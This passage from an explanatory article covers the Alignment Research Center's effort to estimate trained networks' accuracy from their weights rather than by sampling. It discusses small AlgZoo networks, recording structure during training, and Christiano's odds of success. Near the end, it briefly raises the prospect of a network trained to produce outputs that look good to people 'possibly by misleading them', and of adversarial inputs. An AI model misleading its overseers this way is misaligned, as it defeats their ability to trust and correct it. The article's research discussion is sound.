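The smallest of these has 10 weights and compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive multipliers a₀ and a₁ take different values in different regions of the plane. Where they matter most, the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,048. If they were exactly equal, the network would never make a mistake. Because they differ slightly, it fails, but only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly the same. Calculating the error rate from the geometry gives about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.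 This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers can roughly match sampling by using approximate symmetries among the weights.

The researchers can't deduce the accuracy of the trained network with 432 weights, which takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They know what some of its 16 units do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one item left out. They used this idea to build a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other units have dense connections that fit no simple description, and the small errors in each approximation add up.

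The Alignment Research Center says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough". The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) described the target as "surprisingly difficult". *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) calls explaining the AlgZoo networks a "huge milestone" that has not yet been reached.

A commenter on that announcement reported calculating the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights and getting exactly the same result as a count over random samples. This is hard to verify because the code is private. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because a count over random samples would normally differ slightly from the true accuracy by chance. The match suggests that both figures came from the same samples.

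Proofs have done better than estimates on trained networks in one respect. Gross and colleagues certified 95.3% accuracy for trained networks with far less computation than running every input, whereas the only theorem about the accuracy of ARC's network estimates covers untrained networks.

### Does training undo the default assumptions?

In a wide random network, the values in each layer nearly follow a joint bell curve, so an estimator can ignore complicated relations among many units. Training may change this, because it keeps whatever weight changes improve the results, and some of those may work by making many units act together. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that specific relations like these can become much more important in trained networks and that its present method would miss them.

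Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one with random weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the small network's weights moved away from random values.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to find the relations an estimate should include by tracking the network through training. Every network starts out random, and the default assumptions work for random networks. If a second program could record each piece of structure as training adds it, the estimator could use that record to include the right relations at every stage. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. Nobody has found the inductive step, which is the rule for updating the record after each change to the weights.

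Reading a network's finished weights may not be enough to learn how it works. The Alignment Research Center explains that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no feasible analysis of them would show how the network works. A record made during training could still contain that information.

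But the estimate then depends on the record being accurate. Suppose a training program generates many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's high average is due only to luck, so no structure in the network explains it. The record can include the fact that the network was chosen for its high average, but an estimator can't check this without a lot of computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this acceptable because its goal is a recording program with a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness in training. This gives up an advantage of formal proof. Anyone with the weights can check a proof by Gross and colleagues, but to rely on an ARC-style estimate, they also need to know that the record is accurate.

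### Can anyone find the explanations?

The basic form of the matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. An explanation is useful only if it can also be found. The stronger version is that a program running alongside training can find the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If finding the explanation took as long as training the network, the total computing time would double.

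Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them isn't much harder than training. Overall, he estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He is hopeful because mathematicians have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Networks acquire their behaviour through an automatic search, so perhaps a similar search can find the explanations.

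The history of mathematics gives only limited support for this, because explaining a pattern can take far longer than noticing it, as it did for Chebyshev's bias. A program that took about as many times longer than training would be useless for a large network.

Some behaviour also can't be explained by looking only inside the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often occur together in its training text, and no analysis of its arithmetic could show why they do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that facts about the world can be learned from samples in the ordinary way, and that only the network itself needs to be analysed deductively. The network, unlike the world, has been trained to produce outputs that look good to people, possibly by misleading them. This distinction is less convincing when the inputs come from people trying to make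 the network misbehave. ARC has so far spent little time on real-world data.

Chess avoids that difficulty because its rules are fixed and simple to write down. If the matching sampling principle is true, it should be possible to predict how often one chess network beats another by analysing the two networks and the rules, at least as accurately as by playing games for the same computing time. Christiano expects explaining a chess network to be about as hard as explaining a language model. He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
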